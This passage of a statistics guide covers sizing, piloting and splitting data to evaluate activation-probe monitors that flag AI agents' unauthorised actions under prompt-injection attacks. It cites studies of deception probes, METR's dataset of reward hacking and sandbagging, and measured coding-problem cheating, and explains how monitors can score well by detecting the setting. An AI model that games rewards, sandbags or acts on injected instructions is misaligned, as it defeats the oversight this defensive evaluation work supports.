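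A researcher who takes several candidates into the final test still has to correct for their number, so testing five requires 369 positives. The same rule applies in searches for new particles. *The Search Budget of the BSM Resonance Program* (2026) proposes an exploratory scan that produces a frozen list of mass ranges, followed by a confirmation stage that requires more evidence the longer the list is.

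### Choosing a layer without outcomes

The researcher can avoid the search by choosing the layer from information that does not include the study's outcomes, such as results from an earlier model in the same family. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the best layer for probes was the same in base models and the chat models built from them, in every family tested.

When models have different numbers of layers, the researcher can match relative depth. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* read a 28-layer Qwen model at layer 20 because the study's tool for describing activations in words worked on that layer. For two 32-layer models, the study's author, Rishabh Sinha, chose layer 23, about the same fraction of the way through, and searched no other layers. The researcher in the running example could also use layer 23 of 32 and cite that study as the reason.

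A plan that allows some search can still exclude layers by rule. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) excluded the first 30% of layers from selection. Its probes had exceeded an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, and the authors suspected that they were picking up differences between system prompts.

A layer fixed in advance may not be the best one. If the best cell has a gain of 0.03 but the fixed layer has a gain of 0.02, the study needs 558 positives, almost as many as with Bonferroni. As a rough guide, a fixed layer needs fewer positives than a Bonferroni search if it has at least 63% of the best cell's gain.

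A layer and token rule chosen in advance will often perform well enough. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes that differed in layer, token selection, training facts and the pair of honest and deceptive training instructions. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in performance and the token rule 0.6%, while the instructions explained 70.6%. The study then fixed layer 20. However, it had compared only three layers, and the layer may matter more for a probe's small gain over a text-only baseline than for its performance alone. The result also suggests that the plan should fix the wording of the training instructions.

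### Choosing a position from the decision

The token position should depend on when someone has to act on the score. A monitor that blocks unauthorised actions needs its score before the command runs, so the plan for the running example is to read the probe at the last token before the agent starts writing the command. If the score is instead used to decide whether to start the task, the probe should be read at the end of the prompt.

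A search over positions usually favours later ones because more of the run has already happened. Once the behaviour has begun, the probe can recognise it rather than forecast it. One of Sinha's monitors classified the verbal descriptions of the activations. Among attacked runs, it separated unsafe from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.934 when it used all three steps of each run, including the step with the action. With only the two earlier steps, the AUROC was 0.556. A researcher who searched over steps would have chosen the last one and reported a monitor that gives no warning before the action. Correcting for multiple comparisons would not catch this mistake, because the 0.934 is a real result for recognising unsafe behaviour, not for forecasting it.

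Choosing a layer can raise a similar problem. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) looked for a layer at which to edit a video model's internal representation of whether it had enough evidence to answer. It excluded every layer where a probe could already decode the letter of the model's answer, since an edit there would change the answer rather than the state that precedes it.

### When pooled data reward recognising the setting

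Corrections for multiple comparisons guard against chance gains, but a probe can also show a real gain by detecting a condition correlated with the event instead of the event itself. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 runs contain a prompt-injection attack. The attacked runs include 140 of the 200 unauthorised actions, and the 8,000 ordinary runs include the other 60. A detector that outputs 1 for attacked runs and 0 for ordinary ones has an AUROC of 0.76 on the pooled data, but only 0.50 within each group, because all scores within a group are tied.

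Of all positive–negative pairs, 57% match an attacked positive with an ordinary negative, and recognising the attack is enough to order those pairs correctly. Only 38% of pairs compare two runs from the same setting. If the probe recognises attacks slightly better than the text comparator, and so correctly orders another 5.3% of the pairs in that 57% group, the pooled AUROC rises by the full 0.03. That gain would not help the researcher predict which attacked agents will comply.

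Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for testing methods that analyse a model's reasoning, and removed shortcuts like this from one of them, which was to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning. Longer passages of reasoning are more likely to be near their end, so the team balanced positives and negatives within each 500-token range of length. They also kept the numbers of positives and negatives for each prompt within one of each other, so that recognising the prompt would not help.

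A researcher who can't balance the data can compare each positive only with negatives from its own setting and then average over all positives. The attack detector above scores 0.50 on this measure. All 248 positives still contribute, so the power barely changes if each setting has plenty of negatives. The resulting claim is about the average gain within settings.

### Exposure and commitment

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* distinguishes exposure, where the agent has read an attack, from commitment, where it goes on to carry out the attacker's instruction. Sinha proposes separating the two both when testing a monitor and when training it, and calls this double stratification.

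The main experiment used office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The experiment paired each of 40 user tasks with six attacker goals, for 240 attacked runs, and added 40 clean runs. The Qwen model chose an unsafe tool in 141 attacked runs and behaved safely in the other 99. A program assigned these labels by checking whether the first tool the model called was on a list of unsafe tools for that attack.

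Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with unsafe runs as positives and all other runs as negatives.

| Cases compared | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| 141 unsafe against all 139 others | 0.736 |
| 99 attacked but safe against 40 clean | 1.000 |
| 141 unsafe against 99 attacked but safe | 0.629 |
| The same, using only steps before the action | 0.672 |

The pooled AUROC of 0.736 combines a perfect score against the 40 clean runs with 0.629 against the 99 attacked ones. With 400 clean runs instead of 40, the same probe would have had a pooled AUROC of about 0.93 without getting any better at predicting compliance. The probe raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe runs, but also in all 99 attacked runs where the agent behaved safely.

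Sinha then trained only on attacked runs, with unsafe runs as positives and safe runs as negatives, and used only the steps before the action. The score for the same type of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A logistic regression on the activations reached 0.853, and a classifier trained on the words of the visible text reached 0.855. When Sinha kept all runs of a user task in the same fold, the averages fell to 0.795 for the activations and 0.780 for the text. For one such grouping, the difference between them was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.111. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the comparison could reliably detect only a lead of about 0.15 or more. It also did not test whether the probe adds predictive information to the text.

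The choice of negatives in mixed data affects what a probe learns. In the Mistral model's data, 313 of the 353 negatives were attacked but safe. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others predicted compliance before the action with an AUROC of 0.835, but its AUROC for exposure was 0.282, meaning it usually ranked clean runs above attacked-but-safe ones. A probe trained the same way on the OLMo model had AUROCs of 0.785 for compliance and 0.957 for exposure.

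Pooling test sets can also make a probe look worse than it does on any one of them. Sinha tested one probe on four new styles of attack and on a set of travel tasks, and its AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.837. Combining the two sets gave 0.724 because the probe's typical scores differed between them. Sinha had fixed the layer in advance, but made this type of probe the primary monitor after seeing that it transferred best, on test sets with only 33 and 15 positives. Sinha says this choice was post hoc.

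### Defining a slice and paying for it

A slice should be defined using only information, such as whether a run contains an attack, that is available before the outcome. "Runs in which the agent opened a sensitive file" is a poor slice if opening the file can be part of the unauthorised action, because the behaviour being studied then partly determines which runs are analysed.

The power of a claim about one slice depends on the number of positives in that slice. In the example above, 70% of the positives are in attacked runs, so a study that makes its main claim about attacked runs needs 248 / 0.7, or about 354, positives overall. A claim about ordinary runs, which have the other 30%, needs 248 / 0.3, or about 827. At a prevalence of 2%, collecting 827 positives takes about 41,000 runs. These numbers assume that the comparator's AUROC and the correlation r are the same in each slice as in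 the full data, which the researcher should check on exploratory runs.

If the study collects only 248 positives, about 74 come from ordinary runs. For that slice, the standard error is 0.020 and the power to detect a gain of 0.03 is about 34%. Small slices also produce the largest gains by chance, so a researcher who searches many slices will tend to pick a small one.

A study may find a significant gain in attacked runs but not in ordinary runs because it had too little power in the ordinary runs, so this result does not show that the gains differ. Testing for a difference of 0.03 between the two gains requires about 1,180 positives. In the running example, researchers could plan to test the average gain within settings first, then the gain in attacked runs, and treat the analysis of ordinary runs as exploratory.

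### A same-prompt control and a search for the best position

The strictest way to stop a probe from detecting the setting is to give every positive example a negative one with the same prompt. *REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies editing a model's activations early in its reasoning to make its answers safer, but a side analysis used such pairs to test whether activations at that stage indicate that the reasoning will be unsafe. The data contained 467 pairs of one safe and one unsafe continuation of the same prompt, with 46 pairs kept for testing.

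| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.500 |
| Best probe before the reasoning starts | 0.500 |
| Probe early in the reasoning | 0.698 |
| Length alone | 0.826 |
| Words of the reasoning | 0.966 |

Any score computed from the prompt alone is the same for both members of a pair, so its AUROC must be 0.50. The probe's 0.698 therefore reflects something that arose after the prompt. With 46 pairs, the standard error is about 0.055, so the value is clearly above chance but not precise. The text features did much better, but they had a timing advantage because length is known only once the model has finished writing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they have not shown that the activations carry a cleaner signal than surface features.

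Zhang and colleagues also searched for the best position and layer on a different collection of data, and the results looked much stronger. They held out each of six groups in turn and recorded the best combination of position and layer for each. The average AUROC for their 8-billion-parameter model was 0.927. In two of the groups, a probe reached 1.000 and 0.995 at the first token of the reasoning. The safe and unsafe examples in those groups came from different datasets, and the team attributes the scores to differences in source or format. In the three groups drawn from a single source, the best position in the reasoning scored only 0.001, 0.013 and 0.066 higher than the prompt. The best layer also varied between groups, from layer 4 to layer 18.

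For their main comparison of positions, Zhang and colleagues averaged the AUROC over all the layers they tested instead of using the best layer. At the last token of the prompt, the average on held-out data was 0.801 and the best layer reached 0.831. Some of that difference may reflect a layer that really is better, but it is as large as the entire gain in the running example. The choice of reference position mattered more. The average AUROC at the third token of the reasoning was 0.085 higher than at the last token of the prompt, but only 0.027 higher than at the marker that opens the reasoning.

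## Sizing the pilot and collecting enough positive cases

The plan for the running example calls for 248 positive cases, which should take about 12,400 runs. The researcher calculated these numbers by assuming that 2% of runs contain an unauthorised action, that the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, and that almost every run is usable and correctly labelled. A pilot replaces these guesses with measurements, although a small pilot gives poor estimates of some of them. Suppose the researcher runs the agent 1,000 times and finds 20 positives.

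### What the pilot should estimate

| Quantity | How to measure it | What 1,000 runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Count the positives | 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1% |
| Correlation between the two AUROC estimates | Correlate the positives' placement values with and without the probe | If it is 0.8, a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Clustering | Count the positives in each scenario | Whether a few scenarios produce most of them |
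| Label error | Have a second person check every flagged run and a random sample of the rest | Most wrongly flagged runs, but few missed positives |
| Failed runs | Count crashes and runs that nobody can label | If it is 10%, a 95% interval of about 8% to 12% |

Collecting 248 positives takes about 8,100 runs at the upper end of the prevalence interval and about 20,200 at the lower end. Even if the prevalence is exactly 2%, 12,400 runs will produce fewer than 248 positives about half the time. A 95% chance of reaching 248 requires about 13,700 runs, before any allowance for failures.

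That interval is also accurate only if the runs are independent. If the pilot consisted of 100 scenarios with ten runs each, and outcomes within a scenario had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 runs would give about as much information as 357 independent runs. The interval would widen to about 0.8% to 4.0%, and the main study might need 6,200 to 31,000 runs.

The correlation is even less certain. The study needs about 550 positives if the correlation is 0.55 and about 100 if it is 0.92. Measuring the correlation also requires a trained probe. If the researcher trains one on the pilot's 20 positives, even with cross-validation, the estimate will be for a worse probe than the one in the main study.

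Missed positives are hard to measure because they are rare among the unflagged runs. If a second person checks 200 of the 980 unflagged runs and finds no positives, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 15 missed positives compared with the 20 found.

The US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), in *Pilot Studies*, advises researchers to set numerical benchmarks before the pilot starts. In its example of a 12-session course, the benchmark might be that at least 70% of participants in each group attend eight or more sessions. In the running example, the researcher could require that at least 90% of attempts produce a usable run, that two labellers agree on at least 90% of flagged runs, and that no single scenario produces more than 10% of the positives. If the pilot misses a benchmark, the researcher fixes the procedure before spending money on the main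 study.

### Why the pilot should not set the target gain

The pilot also produces an estimate of the gain, with a standard error of about 0.038 and a 95% margin of error of ±0.074. If the true gain is 0.03, about 95% of pilots will give an estimate between −0.044 and 0.104.

About one pilot in five will show no gain or a loss, and the team may abandon a study worth doing. Another one in five will show a gain of 0.06 or more. A team that plans for 0.06 will collect only 62 positives, a quarter of the number it needs, and will probably miss the true gain. In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues warned that these two outcomes are the most likely results of using pilots this way. NCCIH gives the same warning and recommends basing the calculation on the smallest difference that would change what clinicians do.

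Some researchers still use the pilot to check the target. *Interactive Internet-Based Motivational Interviewing Training for HIV Counseling Support Staff*, the protocol for a small trial, takes its target from clinical judgement and checks that it lies inside the pilot's 95% interval. This check is harmless, but it would be of little use in the running example, because the pilot's interval would exclude a gain of 0.03 only if the pilot's estimate fell below −0.044 or above 0.104.

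*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method for estimating how much data a researcher needs to tell two linguistic probes apart. The method directly uses the difference in accuracy between the two probes in a pilot. It applies a theoretical bound to find how many training examples would keep each probe's accuracy within half that difference of the best it could achieve, then sets the test set's size as a fixed share of the training set's size. In the paper's simulations, the recommended sizes always gave a power above 0.8.

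For a probe that reads 4,096 activations, a pilot difference of 0.03 would require about 440,000 training examples. A pilot difference of 0.06 would require a quarter as many, so any error in the pilot estimate carries over to the planned sample size. The bound also contains a counting mistake. Zhu and colleagues assume that each weight can take 2³² values, and they count the possible probes by multiplying 2³² by the number of weights instead of raising it to that power. In their own example, which allows an error of 0.05, correcting this raises the requirement from 40,000 examples to about 73 million. The recommended sizes still worked in their simulations on the tasks they tried, but the theory doesn't explain why. Those tasks also had balanced classes, most of them with 120,000 examples per class.

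### Planning for an uncertain variance

Unlike the target gain, the variance has to be estimated from data, and planners often get it wrong. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, cite a review of clinical trials in which planners had underestimated the variation for 80% of outcomes, and a quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many participants.

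In the running example, the relevant variance is that of the positives' changes in placement value when the probe is added. With s² for this variance and Δ for the target gain, the earlier formula becomes

n₁ ≈ 7.85 × s² / Δ²

A pilot that gives s² = 0.0284 leads back to 248 positives. But the true variance may be higher, and then 248 positives are too few. Browne's solution, in *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995), is to replace s² with an upper confidence limit:

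upper limit = s² × k / χ²

Here k is the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of positives in the pilot. For an 80% limit, χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. With 20 positives in the pilot, k is 19 and χ² is 13.7, so the variance rises by a factor of 1.39 and the main study needs about 343 positives. The main study will then have at least its planned power after about 80% of pilots. A 95% limit gives a factor of 1.88 and about 466 positives.

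*Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2015) compares this with a less cautious method by Julious and Owen, which aims for the planned power on average across pilots. For 19 degrees of freedom, that method raises the requirement by only about 9%, to roughly 270 positives, but it leaves more individual studies with too little power.

Both corrections are approximate for AUROC because they assume normally distributed data. A probe may barely move most positives but move a few a long way. If the kurtosis of these changes, which measures how heavy the tails are, is 6 instead of the normal distribution's 3, the 20 positives provide only about 8 degrees of freedom. The factor for the 80% limit then rises to 1.74, and the study needs about 430 positives. Clustering has a similar effect because positives from the same scenario give less information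 about the variance than independent ones.

A larger pilot reduces the correction but uses more positive cases. The next table assumes that every pilot gives the same variance estimate of 0.0284, and that the researcher uses the 80% limit and does not reuse pilot cases in the final test.

| Positives in the pilot | Factor | Positives in the main study | Total positives | Total runs at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
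| 10 | 1.67 | 415 | 425 | 21,250 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 343 | 363 | 18,150 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 308 | 348 | 17,400 |
| 60 | 1.19 | 294 | 354 | 17,700 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 282 | 382 | 19,100 |

The total is lowest with about 40 positives in the pilot, or 2,000 runs, but anything from 20 to 60 is nearly as good. Whitehead and colleagues describe earlier work with a similar result, in which pilots of 20 to 40 people minimised the total for main trials of 80 to 250. Teare and colleagues also favour a bigger pilot over a bigger correction, and recommend at least 70 people for estimating a standard deviation.

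Other rules of thumb are simpler. Julious (2005), in *Sample size of 12 per group rule of thumb*, recommends 12 people per group when there is no earlier information. *Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* recommends a pilot at least 9% as large as the main trial. These rules were made for trials in which every participant supplies a useful measurement, but two groups of 12 agent runs would contain no positives 62% of the time. The researcher should therefore apply the rules to positives, so the 9% rule gives about 22 of the 248.

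An 80% lower limit for the prevalence is about 1.6%, and collecting 343 positives at that rate takes about 21,200 runs, 71% more than the original 12,400. Even then, the two limits will both hold only about 64% of the time if their errors are independent. Starting with a moderate plan and using the incoming data to decide when to stop usually takes fewer runs.

### When to stop collecting

| Stopping rule | What the researcher may look at before the end | What remains uncertain |
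|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Whether runs have failed | Number of positives, and so the power |
| Fixed number of positives | Outcome labels | Number of runs, and so the cost |
| Re-estimation without the gain | Outcome labels, comparator scores and the variance of the placement changes | Both numbers |
| Group-sequential test | The estimated gain, at planned times only | Whether the study ends early |

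Fixing the number of runs makes the budget predictable, but the power then depends on how many positives those runs produce. If the true prevalence is 1.2%, 12,400 runs will yield about 149 positives and the power will be 58%. A study can also fall just short of its minimum number of positives, as Gao's prompt-injection test did by two cases.

The researcher can instead continue until there are 248 positives. This does not favour the probe, because the decision to stop depends only on the labels and nobody has looked at the probe's scores. The count should include only runs that both labellers have checked, or a later correction could leave the study short. A researcher who runs a scenario in batches should finish the current batch. The prevalence estimate needs a small adjustment because the last run is always a positive. With n₁ positives in N runs, the unbiased estimate is (n₁ − 1)/(N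 − 1). The plan still needs a maximum number of runs in case the behaviour is much rarer than expected.

Partway through the study, the researcher can recalculate the sample size from everything except the result, which statisticians call blinded re-estimation. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* applies this method to prevalence. If the first 6,200 runs of the main study contain 93 positives, the prevalence is 1.5%, and the 155 positives still needed should take about 10,300 more runs. The researcher therefore raises the total from 12,400 to about 16,500.

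The researcher can update the variance in the same way. A program calculates the placement changes and prints only their variance, so the researcher can recalculate how many positives are needed without learning whether the average change is above zero. For two medical tests given to the same patients, *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* identifies the dependence between the tests as the assumption most likely to be wrong. That dependence corresponds to the correlation between AUROCs here.

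*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* reports simulations in which this approach reached the intended power without raising the false-positive rate, but they did not cover AUROC. If a few large improvements account for most of a probe's gain, a high variance suggests that the gain is large. The researcher should therefore include the re-estimation step in the power simulation, set the true gain to zero, and check the false-positive rate.

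Researchers can also use the interim result to re-estimate the sample size. Zapf and Hoyer, in *Unblinded sample size re-estimation for diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a study whose planners expected a test to detect 91% of cases, but it detected 75.8%. They note that such designs are standard in treatment trials but uncommon in diagnostic ones, and that the methods need modification.

Group-sequential tests let the researcher check the gain at planned times but require a stricter threshold. If the researcher instead tests at the halfway point and again at the end, using a threshold of 1.96 standard errors both times, the two-sided false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

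Ganguly and Huang (2025), in *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers*, designed a two-stage test of whether a new cancer marker adds to an established one. They wanted to save stored blood, which is limited and in demand at many laboratories. They measure the gain in sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, but the same stopping limits work for a gain in AUROC if the predictors are frozen and the estimates are roughly normally distributed.

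One of their two rules makes it hard to stop early. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a first look at 124 positives, the researcher stops and claims a gain if the estimate is at least 2.96 standard errors above zero, or about 0.045, and stops without claiming one if the estimate is below about −0.003. Otherwise, the researcher continues to 248 positives and claims a gain if the estimate is at least 1.97 standard errors above zero, or about 0.021. The final test is almost as powerful as it would have been without the early look, but a true gain of 0.03 ends the study early only about 16% of the time. Their other rule lowers the first limit to about 0.033, which raises that chance to 43%, but the researcher must then be prepared to collect about a tenth more positives to keep 80% power.

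The saving is greater for a useless probe, because the first rule stops the study at the halfway point about 43% of the time. But if a study stops early for success under this rule, its estimated gain is at least 0.045, which overstates a true gain of 0.03 by at least half. A fixed number of positives is better for a researcher who needs an accurate estimate of the gain as well as a decision.

### Whether pilot cases may enter the final test

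Teare and colleagues distinguish external pilots, whose data researchers set aside, from internal pilots, whose data may count towards the final result. A pilot in the running example can be internal if the researcher used it only to count positives, check labels and update the variance without seeing the gain. The outcome definition and the predictors must also stay the same. If the researcher used the pilot to choose a layer, train the probe or decide to go ahead because the gain looked promising, its cases can't enter the final test.

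The first stage of a group-sequential study is an exception. Its cases stay in the final test even though the researcher has already seen the gain, because the stricter significance thresholds account for that interim look.

Most probing pilots will be external, because the team will want to inspect the probe's errors and improve it. The team can still use the pilot's positive cases for training. If it would have had to collect those training cases anyway, an external pilot of 20 positives adds less data collection than it appears to.

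### Ways to obtain more positives

If 12,400 runs are too expensive, the researcher can look for positives more efficiently. Each method affects what the results mean.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Population that the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all positives and a random sample of negatives | Same on average | Too high without weights | All runs |
| Run risky settings more often and weight the cases | Correct but less precise | Correct but less precise | All runs |
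| Instruct the model to misbehave | Describes instructed behaviour | Depends on a prevalence the researcher chose | Instructed runs |
| Importance sampling | Correct in theory, but a few cases may dominate | The same | Behaviour that the sampling method reaches |

**Oversampling known positives.** A researcher with a large archive of runs can keep all the positives and a tenth of the negatives, then give each remaining negative a weight of ten to restore the original average precision. If the researcher instead includes each of 20 positives ten times, the AUROC doesn't change, but a program that treats them as 200 separate cases will report a standard error about a third of the correct one.

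**Two-phase sampling.** In medicine, researchers often record the outcome and some cheap facts for everyone, then measure an expensive marker in a selected group. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, shows how to estimate an AUROC, or the difference between two, from such a selection. Each positive–negative pair counts in proportion to

1 / (p₁ × p₀)

where p₁ is the probability that the positive was selected and p₀ is the same for the negative. A researcher with an archive of transcripts can do the same by recomputing activations for selected runs only.

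In the previous section's example, 2,000 of the 10,000 runs contained an attack, and those runs produced 140 of the 200 positives. If the researcher keeps all 200 positives and selects 1,000 negatives in the same proportion (700 attacked and 300 ordinary), a detector that only recognises attacks has an AUROC of 0.50, because attacks are equally common among positives and negatives. Applying the weights recovers 0.76, its AUROC in the full data. The unweighted figure is right for claims about prediction within each setting, and the weighted figure for claims about all runs. Huang also found that weights based on the share of cases actually selected give more precise results than weights based on the intended share.

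The researcher can use the same idea when generating new runs. In this example, 7% of attacked runs and 0.75% of ordinary runs are positive. If half the new runs contain attacks instead of a fifth, the prevalence nearly doubles and 6,400 runs yield 248 positives. But about 224 of these come from attacked runs, and the 24 from ordinary runs need large weights to represent 30% of all positives. After weighting, the 248 positives give about as much precision as 168 unweighted ones. Regaining the original precision takes about 9,400 runs, so the researcher saves a quarter of the runs rather than half. The best mix, with 43% attacked runs, takes about 9,300. These figures assume that the placement changes vary equally in both settings.

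Searching by text is riskier. If the researcher checks only the half of the runs that the text comparator scores highest, the search finds 88% of the positives under the equal-spread conversion. But the comparator's measured AUROC rises from 0.80 to about 0.86, and the study misses the low-scoring positives, where a probe had the most room to help. To correct for this, the researcher can also check a random tenth of the low-scoring half and give each positive found there a weight of ten. With 248 positives in all, this search would find about 222, but the unequal weights would reduce the effective sample size to about 121 positives.

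**Prompted behaviour.** METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has described MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. MALT covers behaviour that could make an evaluation misleading, mainly reward hacking (getting a good score by breaking or ignoring the task's rules) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

METR obtained 1,505 of the 1,676 runs that show such behaviour by instructing models to behave that way. The other 171 occurred naturally, and 103 of those show reward hacking. METR found no natural sandbagging in the runs it searched, so its sandbagging examples come from instructing one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to sandbag. Another model then removed any mention of these instructions from the written reasoning.

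Editing the transcript does not change what the first model processed, so a probe trained on the original activations could learn to recognise the instruction. Recomputing activations from the edited text would train the probe on a transcript the model never produced. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic, and that good performance on MALT is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

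METR found its natural cases through unusual scores, keyword searches, automated classification and human review, so the sample probably overrepresents behaviour that leaves visible traces. Another 8,229 runs are presumed harmless, but nobody has reviewed them. METR expects 6% of these runs, or about 490, to be mislabelled, which is nearly three times the number of natural cases.

METR says the share of positives in MALT does not measure how common the behaviour is. Of the 2,690 reviewed runs, 62% are positive, so a monitor's precision on them would be far higher than in real use. In the running example, prompted cases could help train a probe, but the main claim should be tested on natural ones.

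**Importance sampling** makes the behaviour more likely, then weights each case to correct for the change. If the model would normally produce a piece of reasoning with probability p, but the researcher's method produces it with probability q, the case gets a weight of p/q.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used this method to estimate how often a model would cheat on coding problems at different stages of training. The team inserted the opening words of reasoning that led towards cheating, let the model continue, and weighted the results. At the first stage, the method gave an estimated rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. At a later stage, the method gave an estimate of 1.4, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

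The early estimates were so low because the inserted reasoning described deliberate cheating, while most of the early cheating looked accidental. At the third reported stage, the reasoning in 35 of 56 ordinary cheating runs contained no words related to cheating. A study that relied on this method would have missed most of the behaviour it was meant to cover.

Uneven weights also make AUROC unreliable. If 99 positives have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the 100 cases are only about as informative as 1.2 equally weighted ones. EleutherAI used the trend in its estimates to predict which kinds of cheating would emerge. It reported an AUROC of 1.00, but on only 6 positives and 10 negatives. Eight of the negatives came from models it had not trained to cheat, which the team says made the prediction much easier than in a real training run.

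### Positives for training and positives for testing

The plan uses all 248 positives for testing, so training the probe, the text comparator and the rule that combines them will require more, though perhaps not many. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a revision of their 2025 workshop paper, studied how to train probes with many negatives but few positives.

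They used two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers by a model under pressure. For each task, they trained probes on a few positives with either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes that had the highest AUROCs with the fewest positives.

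| Task | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The extra negatives helped most when there were ten positives or fewer, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. When the team tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 for probes trained on the smallest sets. For probes trained on larger sets, they lowered both.

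Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write new spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real emails. Generating ten or twenty times as many reduced performance, possibly because the probes began to learn the generating model's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. Generated positives belong only in training data, since testing on them would measure how well the probe recognises the generating model's imitations of the behaviour.

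These results do not reduce the number of positives needed for testing. The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives, which was possible because spam is common and the honesty benchmark pressures models into giving false answers. A team with only ten examples of an unauthorised action could train a probe on them, but would have none left for testing it.

Training on too few positives can increase the total number a study needs. Suppose a probe trained on 50 positives adds 0.02 to the comparator's AUROC, and one trained on 150 adds 0.03. Testing the first probe requires 558 positives, for a total of 608, while testing the second requires 248, for a total of 398. But the extra training cases may also improve the text comparator, leaving the probe with less to add. The researcher can check this before the main study by training both predictors on increasing numbers of exploratory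 positives and plotting how each one improves.

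## Separating exploration from a frozen confirmation split

Suppose the researcher in the running example can collect 17,500 runs, which should contain about 350 positives. The final test needs about 250 of them, leaving about 100 for training the predictors, choosing a layer and trying out ideas. The final test is only valid if the researcher keeps its data out of these earlier steps.

### What each part of the data may decide

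| Part of the data | What the researcher may decide on it |
|---|---|
| Training | The weights of the probe, the comparator and the rule that combines them, and the constants used to rescale activations |
| Exploratory | The layer, the position, the exclusion rules, the exact outcome, and whether the idea is worth testing |
| Threshold calibration | The score above which the monitor raises an alarm |
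| Confirmation | Whether the main claim passes |

Training and exploration can share cases because neither supports a confirmatory claim. Calibration needs separate cases because a probe partly memorises its training negatives and gives them unusually low scores. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and cause extra false alarms. Setting aside 1,000 runs for calibration removes about 20 positives from the other splits. The running example needs no calibration set because its primary metric, incremental AUROC, doesn't use a threshold.

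Information from the test cases can also leak through preprocessing. *Have I Seen Enough?* avoids this by rescaling activations with means and standard deviations from the training cases alone. For confirmation data in general, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

### Splitting by scenario and checking for duplicates

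Suppose 10,000 runs come from 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, and 50 risky scenarios produce 140 of the 200 positives. If the researcher splits the runs at random, nearly every risky scenario will have runs in both the training and the test data. A probe that only learned to recognise those 50 scenarios will have an AUROC of 0.83 on the test runs and 0.50 on new scenarios. The text comparator can memorise scenarios too, so the probe's measured gain over it partly depends on which of the two memorises better.

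The solution is to assign each scenario as a whole to either the exploration split or the confirmation split. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, built a benchmark of 34,000 examples in which a web agent should carry out an action, ask first or refuse. They grouped the examples by scenario before splitting the data, kept each group in one split, and then searched for exact and semantic overlaps between the splits. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, used questions about images that earlier researchers had altered in five ways, and kept all questions derived from the same original in one split. If several scenarios share a template, it is safer to keep all of them in the same split.

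Published splits need checking for overlap too. Gao tested monitors on LASR, a dataset for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, and found that 207 of its 969 test requests also appeared in its training data. Of those 207, 52 were also in the data Gao used to set the alarm thresholds. Gao reported an AUROC for the combined monitor of 0.935 on the full test set and 0.943 on the 762 test requests that appeared nowhere else, so the overlap had not inflated the result.

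A program can find exact copies by stripping out formatting and comparing what remains. It can also rank pairs of runs by text similarity, so that a person can read the closest pairs and identify near-copies. If a confirmation scenario has a copy in the exploratory data, deleting the exploratory copy before training preserves the positives needed for the test.

Rare positives can also be unevenly divided by chance. *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (2026), which predicts depressive symptoms from childhood essays, used a single split stratified by outcome, so both sides had the same share of positives. Its test set of 1,446 people had about 98 positives. An unstratified split of the same size could easily have had from 81 to 115. To stratify whole scenarios, the researcher can group them by their number of positives and send five out of every seven in each group to confirmation. This uses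 the outcome labels but no scores, so it doesn't favour the probe.

### Dividing 350 positives

The researcher could use 100 positives for exploration and 250 for confirmation, or 175 for each. With r = 0.8 and a true gain of 0.03, the first split gives 80% power and the second gives 65%, but the second leaves more data for choosing a probe.

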